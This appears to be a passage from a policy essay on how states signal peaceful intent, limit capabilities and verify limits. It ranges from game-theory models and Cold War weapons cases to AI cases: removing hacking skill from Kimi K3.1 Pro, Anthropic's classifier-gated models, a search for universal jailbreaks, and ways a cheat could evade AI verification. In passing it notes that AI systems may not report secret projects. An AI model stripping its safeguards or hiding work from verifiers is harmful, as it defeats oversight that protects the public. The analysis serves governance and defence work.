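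The bigger limitation is that X was threatening war. Respondents found a threat more credible when X had sunk a large cost into it, and they may have been right to, but this does not mean that a large sunk cost should also persuade them that X is peaceful.

### Kydd's model of building trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has the best-developed answer to how states can show peaceful intent. In his model, two states that are unsure of each other begin by cooperating on something fairly minor. Yoder and Haynes (2020) give a version with these scores in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*.

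| What happens | Score for a benign state | Score for an aggressive state |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It exploits a state that cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Neither cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other exploits it | −1 | −1 |

Both types of state suffer equally from being exploited, but only an aggressive state would rather exploit a partner than cooperate with it. The states play two rounds, choosing at the same time in each and seeing the result of the first before the second. The scores in the first round can be larger or smaller than those in the second.

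Suppose two states each see a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and the two rounds are equally important. We can then assume that benign states cooperate in the first round and aggressive ones do not, and check whether either type would want to switch.

- A benign state that cooperates expects 0 from the first round, because the good and bad outcomes cancel out. If the other side is benign too, both will cooperate again for a score of 2, which adds 0.67 on average. Holding back would bring it 0.33 in the first round and nothing afterwards, so it cooperates.
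- An aggressive state that pretends to be benign expects to lose 0.33 in the first round and make 0.67 by exploiting its partner in the second, for a total of 0.33. If it exploits its partner at once, it expects 0.67. It therefore does so, and shows what it is.

If the first round were only half as important, the aggressive state would do better by pretending. If it were three times as important, the benign state would be too frightened to cooperate. Separation needs stakes in between. When t is the chance that the other side is benign, and is below one half, these scores give the range

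2t < first-round stakes ÷ second-round stakes < 2t ÷ (1 − 2t)

| Chance that the other side is benign | First-round stakes that separate the types, as a share of second-round stakes |
|---|---|
| 33% | 67% to 200% |
| 20% | 40% to 67% |
| 10% | 20% to 25% |
| 5% | 10% to 11.1% |
| 1% | 2% to 2.04% |

Kydd concluded that benign states can always find a way to reassure each other, however mistrustful they are at first. The table supports this, since the range never disappears, but it does become extremely narrow. Two states that see a 10 per cent chance of goodwill must find an issue that is between a fifth and a quarter as important as the one they really care about, and agree on how important it is. At 1 per cent, they would have to judge its importance more precisely than any diplomat can. Reassurance may therefore be very difficult in practice, even if Kydd is right that it is always possible.

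### The model in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates at Purdue University, play this game for money. The computer paired them at random and assigned each a benign or aggressive type, with payoffs to match. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. First-round stakes ranged from one fifth to twice the second-round stakes, and a player could earn at most a dollar in the second round. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and said how sure they were.

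The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd expected. As the first-round stakes rose, aggressive players quickly stopped pretending to be benign, while benign players kept cooperating for longer. The share of cooperative signals that came from benign players rose from less than 60 per cent at the lowest stakes to nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Players also trusted a partner more after a costlier signal. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

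But pairs of benign players cooperated far less often than the model predicts. In 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes, it predicts that they will always cooperate in the second round. Averaged over the three levels of trust, they did so just over 40 per cent of the time at the best stakes. Even with high initial trust, they cooperated at most 54 per cent of the time. When initial trust was low, they failed to cooperate between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

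Some of this was excessive suspicion, since benign players held back 43 per cent of the time when they could expect to earn more by cooperating. In one high-trust condition, they could expect 91 cents from cooperating first and 65 cents from refusing. Players who held back when they should have cooperated also learned less from a partner's friendly move, guessing the partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

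Yoder and Haynes take this as limited support for Mearsheimer's pessimism as a description of how some people think. It does not support the claim that rational states *must* assume the worst, because the suspicious players were losing money. Their suspicion was still a problem for everyone else, since a benign player who expects other benign players to refuse has less reason to cooperate.

Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for heads of government. Experienced leaders might read signals better, or they might be more frightened because a mistake could mean losing their country. The experiment also favored the theory by giving players the exact odds and payoffs, which real governments have to guess.

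### Montgomery's objection and the Soviet troop cuts

The narrow ranges in Kydd's model illustrate Montgomery's objection that a concession large enough to prove good motives usually leaves the sender vulnerable. Yoder and Haynes call this the "Goldilocks problem", because the signal must be neither too small to convince nor too dangerous to send. The states that most need to reassure each other are often the least able to take that risk.

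Even large troop cuts can be weak evidence of peaceful intent. By Nikita Khrushchev's own figures, the Soviet armed forces shrank from about 5.8 million people in 1955 to 3.6 million by the start of 1960, when he announced a further cut of 1.2 million. These reductions did little to convince Washington that Soviet aims were peaceful. Khrushchev was relying more on nuclear missiles, so he could give up soldiers without giving up much power. An aggressive Soviet government with the same missiles might have made the same cuts. He suspended the last cut in July 1961, as the crisis over Berlin grew worse.

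In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 within two years. The cut was well under half the size of the reductions in the late 1950s, but it changed Western opinion much more. Gorbachev promised to withdraw and disband six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, and to remove assault and bridging units. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have depended on forces like these, so giving them up would have been a much greater sacrifice for a Soviet government that was planning such an attack than for one that was not.

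The 1988 Soviet cuts were also an imperfect test of intentions. The Soviet economy was in trouble, which gave even an aggressive government a reason to save money. Gorbachev had also already signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles and begun withdrawing from Afghanistan, and Western governments were judging the cuts together with these steps. Some of the most convincing evidence came in 1989, when communist governments fell across Eastern Europe and the Soviet troops still stationed there did not intervene.

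Montgomery's warning about exposure was partly right in this case. The Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so the cuts did not put it at much risk of invasion, and a state without that protection might not have dared to make them. But Soviet troops had also held its alliance together. Once the other members knew that Moscow would not use force to keep them, the alliance collapsed, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had collapsed too. The troop cuts were only one of many causes, but a leader considering a similar gesture could reasonably find the precedent discouraging.

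## Giving up or limiting the capability

Unlike a statement of intent, a limit on capability reduces the harm its holder could do, whatever the holder wants. Western officials could disagree about why Gorbachev was disbanding six tank divisions and still agree that, once disbanded, those divisions could not be used in an invasion.

In the threshold rule, a promise is an attempt to lower p, the probability of an attack, while a limit lowers L, the loss if the attack comes. The threshold was 5 per cent when the observer would lose 5 by taking preventive action and 100 in an attack. If a limit cuts the possible loss from an attack to 20, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. If it cuts that loss to 4, the observer would lose more by preventing an attack than by suffering one, so it should leave the neighbour alone even if an attack is certain and does not need to know the neighbour's type.

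That holds only while the limit lasts. Suppose the neighbour scraps weapons that could inflict a loss of 100 but can rebuild them. If rebuilding takes years, the observer might have a nine-in-ten chance of noticing in time to stop it, as in the earlier example, where the threshold was about 34 per cent. If rebuilding takes a few weeks and the chance of noticing in time is one in two, the observer's average loss from an aggressive neighbour is 52.5 and the threshold falls to about 10 per cent. The value of a limit therefore depends on how quickly the holder could reverse it and whether outsiders could tell.

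### Removing, blocking and slowing

Patell and Guest use the term *foreclosure guarantee* for a step that makes a harmful act very difficult or impossible later, instead of just penalizing it. Penalties have to grow with the stakes, but if an act is impossible, it doesn't matter how much the holder would gain from it. Few real limits go that far, though, and a state that becomes much more powerful may find new ways to undo limits it accepted earlier.

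A holder can remove a capability, block its use or slow its acquisition.

| Limit | Examples | How fast the holder could reverse it | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a capability | Destroying a stockpile; leaving hacking material out of an AI model's training | Months or years if the factories and experts have gone, much less if a spare plant or copy remains | They can watch the destruction, but cannot easily tell whether anything is left |
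| Blocking its use | A lock on a warhead; a filter on requests to an AI model | Minutes, for whoever holds the key | They can test the block, but cannot see who is able to lift it |
| Slowing its acquisition | Closing a reprocessing plant; postponing the training of a new model | At any time, though the holder cannot quickly make up the time it has lost | They can see large plants and data centres, but not always the work inside |

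States already fit nuclear warheads with locks, called permissive action links, that prevent unauthorised use. As Patell and Guest note, these locks constrain individuals but not the military as a whole. They protect well against a rogue officer but do little to reassure a foreign government, because the people it fears have the codes.

Patell and Guest distinguish guarantees about what an AI system can do from guarantees about what it tends to do (its propensities). A system with a propensity guarantee might be able to design a terrible weapon but would reliably refuse, even if its operator asked. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals that reliable, and anyone with access to the model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply remove the refusals.

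Researchers have proposed building mechanisms into AI chips that might slow or prevent a system's acquisition of particular capabilities. These mechanisms would be harder to reverse than a refusal, but the technology may take several years to develop.

### The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive work such as immunisation. The programme was large. The military had accepted seven agents for use, and plants such as the one at Pine Bluff in Arkansas could produce 650 tons a month.

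The United States put the limit into effect by destroying its biological weapons stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converting the facilities (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). Britain proposed a treaty banning such weapons everywhere, with on-site inspection and a ban on research. American and Soviet negotiators dropped both provisions before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The Soviet leadership had already approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme at the end of 1971.

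A common explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the Americans had stopped. American agencies had given them some reason for doubt. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that a secret offensive programme was continuing. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages ended by the middle of that year.

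Historians of the programme give a mixed account of how much this mattered. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote in their long history, published that year, that the false stories had persuaded Soviet leaders and may have led to a massive expansion of the anthrax programme. Two years later Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the disinformation did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. The two claims are compatible, since a government could have decided to cheat for its own reasons and then made more anthrax because it thought the Americans were making it too.

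Leitenberg also points out that Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme, and that the Central Committee documents he obtained never mention the disinformation. The documents are weak evidence, since they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. The Soviet programme's start in 1928 is stronger evidence. By Leitenberg's account, no other country had a programme then, so Soviet leaders did not need an American one to want their own.

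Soviet scientists heard that the treaty was a cover for continued American work. Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet programme before emigrating, later decided that he and his colleagues had been gullible. The New York Review of Books' *Science without conscience is the death of the soul* quotes his belief that the most senior officials "must have known all along" that there was no serious American programme. Many of the scientists therefore probably did doubt that the Americans had stopped, but there is little evidence that this doubt motivated their leaders.

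A simpler reason the renunciation did little to restrain Moscow is that the United States kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so the worst it could do to the Soviet Union hardly changed. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had argued for the renunciation, said in an interview for PBS's *Plague War* that the country did not need biological weapons because it could do the job with nuclear ones. A state loses little by giving up a capability that has a good substitute, so doing so reassures others less.

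The Soviet programme also shows that destroying a stockpile may achieve little. In discussions that began in 1986, the Politburo considered destroying its biological stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. The rest included at least seven or eight standby plants, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Foreign observers could have confirmed that the stocks were destroyed and still learned almost nothing about what the Soviet Union could do a year later.

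Knowledge is even harder to destroy. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work already visible in the earlier American programme, and that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical details of its weapons. Destroying the American stocks could not undo what others had learned from the programme.

### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI tried to remove part of a dangerous capability from a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is *open-weight*, so anyone can download its weights and run or modify it. Blocking dangerous requests would have been a poor choice, because a downloader could remove the refusals. In July, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, and its British counterpart had found that the safeguards on the previous model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

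*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during its later training. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chose. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the new model's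 gain over Kimi K3.

This is probably because hacking and programming are largely the same skill. A programmer who repairs a flaw must find it, work out which input triggers it, and trigger it to make sure. An attacker takes the same steps and then goes further. If a developer removes everything that teaches a model to do these things, the model will be bad at repairing software. However, the comparison probably understates what removal could achieve, because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of K3 and so kept whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

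Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's most capable models did better than specialised protein models, though they had not been trained for the task. A developer that wants to leave out such abilities must therefore look for ones it may not know the model has, and suppress them.

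Moonshot's limit would also be easy to reverse. The company has already trained a version that scores 90.5 per cent and, unless it has deleted that version, could use it immediately. Anyone who downloads the released model can train it further on hacking material, which takes some skill and computing power but far less than building a model from scratch. Outsiders can test what the released model does, but those tests can't reveal what else Moonshot has kept.

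### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic blocked use instead. In June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure. Anthropic said in its announcement that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to involve cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Anthropic switched off the cyber safeguards for Mythos 5's first users and planned to give selected biologists a version with only the biology and chemistry safeguards removed.

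The block makes a large difference to an ordinary user. On a test of offensive hacking, Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 40, according to Anthropic's figures in Wexler's *Anthropic is sending Mythos 5, the model it called too dangerous*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, which seems too strong for a model that scored 40 per cent. Still, a user whom the classifiers divert to Opus 4.8 gets a model that scored about half as high, while Moonshot's cuts lowered its model's score by about a tenth. The comparison is rough because the tests are different.

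The classifiers also held up fairly well under attack. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it can catch an attacker first.

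None of this limits Anthropic, which showed how quickly it could lift the cyber safeguards by launching Mythos 5 on the same day. Like a permissive action link, the safeguards restrain only people who cannot unlock them. Someone worried about criminals using Fable 5 therefore has good reason to be reassured, but a rival government worried about the United States does not, because Anthropic released Mythos 5 in collaboration with the American government.

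### Costs, exposure and successor models

Any limit on capability gives up benefits. Anthropic's protein designers found that Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong drug candidates. Most biology requests to Fable 5 go to a weaker model because Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". Moonshot argues that hacking skill also has benefits, for example when people check old software that seldom gets a security review.

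Removal takes the ability away from everyone, while blocking can reduce these losses because the developer can make exceptions, as Anthropic plans to do for biologists. But the developer then has to judge the intentions of everyone it exempts, which is the difficulty the limit was supposed to avoid.

A country would have to give up more to reassure another country completely. Patell and Guest point out that an AI system that refuses to design weapons could still make discoveries that people turn into weapons without its help. Preventing this would mean keeping AI out of much ordinary science, and it is hard to imagine a government agreeing to that.

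A limit can also leave its holder vulnerable to others who accept none. On Moonshot's own test, the rival Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash solved 85.7 per cent of the tasks, so a criminal who wants a better hacking tool than the released Kimi can download DeepSeek's. American developers face a similar problem. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three new simulated computer networks. In June Anthropic was giving that level of ability only to users it had chosen, but by November anyone could download it, even after Moonshot's cuts to Kimi.

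Five months can be valuable if defenders use them to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. AISI had estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking, so defenders should have expected a delay of about this length. That is a reason to treat a single developer's limit as a head start and to plan for its end.

Meselson answered the objection that giving up a capability leaves a state exposed by arguing that the spread of biological weapons could only harm the United States, and that it could not ask others to stop while running its own programme. He also thought that many more countries would have had vigorous programmes if the Americans had continued, which is plausible but hard to check. Ending its own programme gave the United States little influence over Moscow. American and British leaders and officials pressed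 the Soviet government to close its programme on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, but it did not. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, but Russia was still keeping foreigners out of three military laboratories when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

Patell and Guest instead reply that a state may accept a limit for its own benefit. If American restraint prevents a war with a nuclear power, the United States gains too. During the Cold War, it sometimes chose nuclear forces that favoured stability over ones better suited to winning a war. This argument is persuasive as long as the limit leaves the state able to defend itself. The *active shields* they discuss, hypothetical weapons that could fire only in response to an attack, would meet that condition. But such weapons would need sensors that reliably recognise an attack,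 and the warning system Schelling describes could not always tell a plane from a seagull.

Even a good limit on one AI model may not carry over to the next. Moonshot replaced K3 within months, and it will have to decide again what to remove from K3.1 Pro's successor. If a developer has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a limit each time it builds a new model, the limit has a 59 per cent chance of surviving five new models. AI systems also help to build their successors, so a model that cannot hack might still help to train one that can.

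Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would refuse to help build a successor unless the successor carried the same guarantee. They doubt that anyone could make this work across many generations, and they see dangers in succeeding. Developers need to be able to change a model's goals when they discover a mistake, and a method that made good principles permanent could also make bad ones permanent.

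A better solution may be to bind the developer with a law or contract that covers every model it trains. A court could enforce this against a company, but a rival government would still have to trust the state that runs the court. The rival may have to settle for a temporary limit, which can be enough if it expects to catch up before the limit expires.

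## Checking that limits are kept

An inspector can count tanks but can't read a government's plans, so states that want to check each other usually agree on rules about objects and conduct. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) leaves out agreements that are only about beliefs or intentions, because no outside evidence would show whether a state was keeping them. A declaration of peaceful intent may still help build a norm, but a rule about where certain objects must be is easier to check because breaking it leaves traces.

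Observers then infer what they can about a state's intentions. If they discover that it has hidden a factory it promised to declare, they have good reason to suspect its plans. Admitting inspectors at short notice is weaker evidence of good faith, because a state with an excellent hiding place might admit them too.

Repeated inspection also works better when a government changes its mind or is replaced, because an inspector who returns every month only has to find out what has happened since the last visit.

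### What an inspection gives away

Although inspection might substitute for trust, states seldom use it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that an inspection open enough to reveal cheating may also reveal information useful to an attacker. An inspector searching an air base for banned missiles also sees the radar, the guards and the condition of the aircraft, and may be a spy.

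In their model, one state might arm, and the other might respond with war or its own arms build-up. A deal between them must make detection likely enough that secret arming isn't worthwhile, without letting inspectors learn so much that their government would rather attack than keep the deal.

The earlier example of hidden arming shows how these requirements can conflict. Cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passed about 69 per cent. Suppose that the observer has a 30 per cent chance of detection without any inspectors, and that attacking would then leave it 20 worse off than keeping the peace. Inspections raise the chance of detection, but every ten percentage points also reveal enough about the target's defences to make an attack worth 6 more. Above a detection chance of about 63 per cent, the observer would do better by attacking, so any inspections thorough enough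 to deter cheating would also put the target at risk of attack. If every ten points made an attack worth only 3 more, any detection chance from about 69 to 96 per cent would deter cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal nothing the inspecting side could use militarily. Monitoring can then be good enough for that side to respond to cheating as well as it could have responded to open arming, so it risks nothing by signing, and both sides save the cost of an arms race. Inspection could therefore remove the doubt that leads to war in Debs and Monteiro's model, if the inspecting side could credibly promise not to exploit what it learned. Coe and Vaynman see the difficulty of making that promise credible as another commitment problem.

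How bad the trade-off is depends on what inspectors are looking for and what else is nearby. A ban on turning fissile material into bombs would need much more intrusive inspections than a ban on producing the material. Production takes large, slow plants, and there are few of them, while bomb-making is small, quick work that could happen at many military bases and look like ordinary explosives testing. A country with a free press and privately owned plants also has fewer secrets to lose than one where the army runs everything.

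Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its armed forces for fear of exposing their weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections because it wanted to be sure of staying ahead of Germany. But the powers did limit battleships, which spies could count. Similarly, the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests, the kind that needed intrusive checks, as War on the Rocks points out.

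Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq, arguing that Saddam Hussein obstructed the most intrusive inspections because he thought the United States would use the results to help overthrow him. Two other explanations are his fear of Iran and his officials' fear of admitting old deceptions. All three may be true, so Iraq is only moderate evidence for any one of them.

The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure measures the size of these cases, not how often the trade-off decided the outcome. A government that doesn't want a deal can always complain that inspectors are spies, and historians may find that complaint in its files whether or not spying was its real concern.

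### South Africa's dismantled bombs

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and took them apart before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It melted their uranium into ingots. That September it signed an inspection agreement with the IAEA and declared several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium, without mentioning its former weapons programme.

IAEA inspectors call a declaration correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if nothing is missing from it. Weighing the ingots could show only that South Africa's declaration was correct. But inspectors had just discovered how much Iraq had hidden, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to check completeness as well, according to its *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993).

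Inspectors can check that a plant is keeping to its limits by working out how much it should have produced. If an enrichment plant takes in uranium containing 700 kilograms of the isotope needed for bombs, and an estimated 300 kilograms ends up in the waste, the product should contain 400 kilograms. If the owner declares only 375, the missing 25 could be enough for a bomb. But this could also be a mistake, because underestimating the waste by about 8 per cent would produce the same gap.

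In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory, the inspectors describe what this involved. The South Africans had kept 15 years of operating records, apparently against their own rules, and the team used hand calculators to reconstruct the plants' output from them. Agencies from several countries, including the FBI, dated samples of the paper and ink to check that the records weren't recent forgeries. To estimate the uranium in the waste, inspectors had to measure drums on a hillside. Thousands of drums stood there among cobras and pythons, which made it difficult to take a proper random sample.

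In September 1992 the IAEA reported "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium balance at two South African plants, but no sign of a weapons programme, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. The leader of the inspection team later said that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, because South Africa had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. That may be true, but it is a recollection, and the 1992 report did not hint at this concern.

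The inspectors had to confirm that the bombs were gone. South Africa had kept important parts from each bomb and numbered records of what had gone into it. Two inspectors spent about four days in a vault matching the parts to the records. South Africa allowed only two because it did not want weapons experts to see the design. The IAEA team then filled trucks with the programme's papers and burned them in the desert so that nobody could use them to rebuild the bombs. After that, no later inspector could repeat the check, and the team could not be sure that there were no copies.

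By September 1993 the declared quantity of highly enriched uranium matched what the smaller plant could have produced, once the IAEA counted the uranium from the bombs. Questions about low-enriched uranium took longer to resolve. The agency's conclusions for 2010 were the first to include South Africa among the states where it had found no indication of undeclared nuclear material. Part of the delay was procedural, since that conclusion requires an additional inspection agreement that South Africa did not adopt until 2002.

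South Africa was about as favourable a case as inspectors could hope for. The government wanted people to believe it, promised access to any place at any time, and had already given up the weapons whose secrets it might have wanted to protect. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* puts South Africa and Iraq at opposite ends of the range of cooperation, yet concludes that inspectors in both countries needed a coherent technical picture of the whole programme. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Kelley draws on his work in South Africa, Iraq and Libya to warn that success there does not guarantee success next time.

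### What four clean inspections prove

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a country has a secret site, and each round of inspections would find such a site half the time. Of 1,000 such countries, about 100 would have a site. Four rounds of inspections would miss about 6 of those sites, and would also find nothing in the 900 countries without one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a country with four clean rounds has a secret site is therefore about 0.7 per cent.

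That calculation assumes that inspectors will eventually find every secret site if they keep looking. Suppose instead that 20 of every 100 secret sites would escape every method the inspectors use, perhaps because they are deep underground and have very loyal staff. Four rounds of inspection would then miss those 20 and 5 of the other 80, so the chance is about 2.7 per cent. More rounds could find the 5 but never the 20, so the chance can't fall below about 2.2 per cent.

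| Clean rounds | Chance of a secret site if inspectors could find any site | Chance if a fifth of sites escape every method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 8 | 0.04% | 2.2% |

An observer with a threshold of 5 per cent for preventive action could relax after two rounds in either case. If its threshold were 1 per cent and a fifth of sites were out of reach, no number of rounds would be enough, and it would need a different kind of evidence. A whistleblower protection programme that exposed half of the sites inspectors could never find would reduce the lowest achievable figure to about 1.1 per cent.

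Nobody knows whether inspectors are unable to reach a fiftieth of sites, a fifth or a half. Inspectors learn about the sites they missed only when someone else finds them. Iraqi officials concealed much of the country's biological weapons programme for years, and Coe and Vaynman write that it came to light only because Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel.

### Known models and unknown models

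Claims about a known AI model are the easier kind to check. If a developer says its model refuses to help with bioweapons, outsiders with access to the model can test that claim. But developers often make even these claims difficult to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 developers and could directly verify only 21 per cent from the information released alongside them. Developers could probably raise that figure considerably by publishing more of their methods.

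Testing a known model cannot show that its developer has no other model, such as the stronger version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot may have kept in reserve. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can easily prove it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may struggle to prove that it lacks one.

In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the task breaks down into four checks.

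| What the verifier must establish | How a cheat might get around it |
|---|---|
| Declared computing work happened as described | Submit false records of a training run |
| Declared models, data and code follow the rules | Declare a banned model and hope nobody notices |
| Known data centres did no other large-scale work | Run a secret project on their spare capacity |
| Nobody has an undeclared data centre or a large scattered stock of chips | Build a hidden data centre |

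A cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade. If three checks would each catch a violation 95 per cent of the time, but the search for hidden data centres would catch one only 30 per cent of the time, the overall chance of detection is roughly 30 per cent. Spending money on better tests of known models would not raise that chance.

These proposals cover only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as using thousands of advanced chips for several months. Someone running a stolen copy of a powerful model on a few machines could stay below that threshold.

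### Tracking chips

Developers make AI models from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms fit on a portable drive, but computing power needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. Chips therefore have roughly the same role in these proposals as uranium has in nuclear inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would limit the scale of AI training and track chips as one way to check compliance.

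Under a tracking system, owners would first report their large collections of chips, perhaps in a shared register, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Governments would use satellites and other intelligence to look for large buildings and power supplies that nobody had declared. If manufacturers had made a million chips and inspectors could locate 970,000, at most 30,000 chips from known production could be hidden. That is still enough for a large project, and the total would not include chips made in a secret factory.

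Armies may object to revealing where their chips are, since an enemy could use that information to choose targets. Harack and colleagues suggest sealed, monitored enclosures that the owner could move to secret locations. Baker and colleagues think the danger may be tolerable anyway, because the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Chip tracking will probably become less useful with time, because as chips and algorithms improve, a developer will need fewer chips to reach any given level of ability. Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to watch the most advanced work while others prepare defences, and don't expect it to prevent access to a particular capability indefinitely.

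### Confirming what a data centre ran

Finding a data centre does not tell inspectors what its chips are doing, and its owner will not want to hand over valuable models and data. Harack and colleagues and Baker and colleagues describe ways to check the work without exposing it. In outline:

1. While the chips work, trusted hardware records a short digital fingerprint of the code, data and model. Nobody can reconstruct the contents from the fingerprint, but any change to the contents would change it.
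2. The owner later sends the full records, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
3. Computers there recalculate the fingerprints to confirm that these are the real records.
4. They repeat parts of the work and run the other side's tests, which the owner has not seen and so cannot prepare for.
5. Only a brief result, such as pass or fail, leaves the building.

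If this worked perfectly, the inspecting side would learn only whether its rival had complied, so there would be no trade-off between transparency and security. In practice, both sides would have to trust the hardware that makes the fingerprints, and the proposals differ on where that hardware should be.

One option is to use security features inside AI chips. Some leading chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without seeing each other's data. AISI has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions. Chinese officials would also have to trust Nvidia, and American officials Huawei, because no one can inspect the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

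Another option is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic between chips. It can use older and simpler components, which rival states could inspect or even manufacture together. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such external devices in as little as several months of focused work. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because nobody has yet shown how to use the traffic to confirm that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared.

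Inspectors could also measure electricity use and compare it with what the declared work should have needed. This would be relatively easy to add to existing data centres, but the margin of error matters more as the number of chips grows. If measurements leave 5 per cent of the work unexplained, a developer with 10,000 chips could hide the work of 500, which is below the threshold for a large project. With a million chips, a developer could hide the work of 50,000, which is enough to train a very capable model.

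A cheat might instead divide a banned training run into many small jobs that look harmless. Harack and colleagues suggest checking small jobs at random. If someone splits a run into 1,000 jobs and inspectors examine 1 per cent of all jobs, the chance that they examine none of the 1,000 is less than 1 in 20,000. Inspectors would still have to recognise a job as part of a banned run, which may be harder than selecting one to examine.

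### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Baker and colleagues identify six layers of verification, each of which could in principle complete all four checks. The three technical layers are chip features, network taps and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The United Nations Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, and warns that developers' reports on their own systems, which some laws now require, don't remove the need for outside checks.

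Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know the secret. If 200 people know about a banned project and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With only 20 people, it is 18 per cent. These figures assume that people decide independently and are equally willing to talk, but a government running a secret project would choose loyal staff and might threaten their families. AI could also weaken this method, because a secret project may need fewer people as AI systems do more of the work of building AI, and those systems will not necessarily report it.

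Interviews can reveal contradictions between people's stories, although a well-prepared team may lie successfully. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other side's permission, but they often can't share it without revealing how they got it. They may also lose access to their sources if a rival learns what they know.

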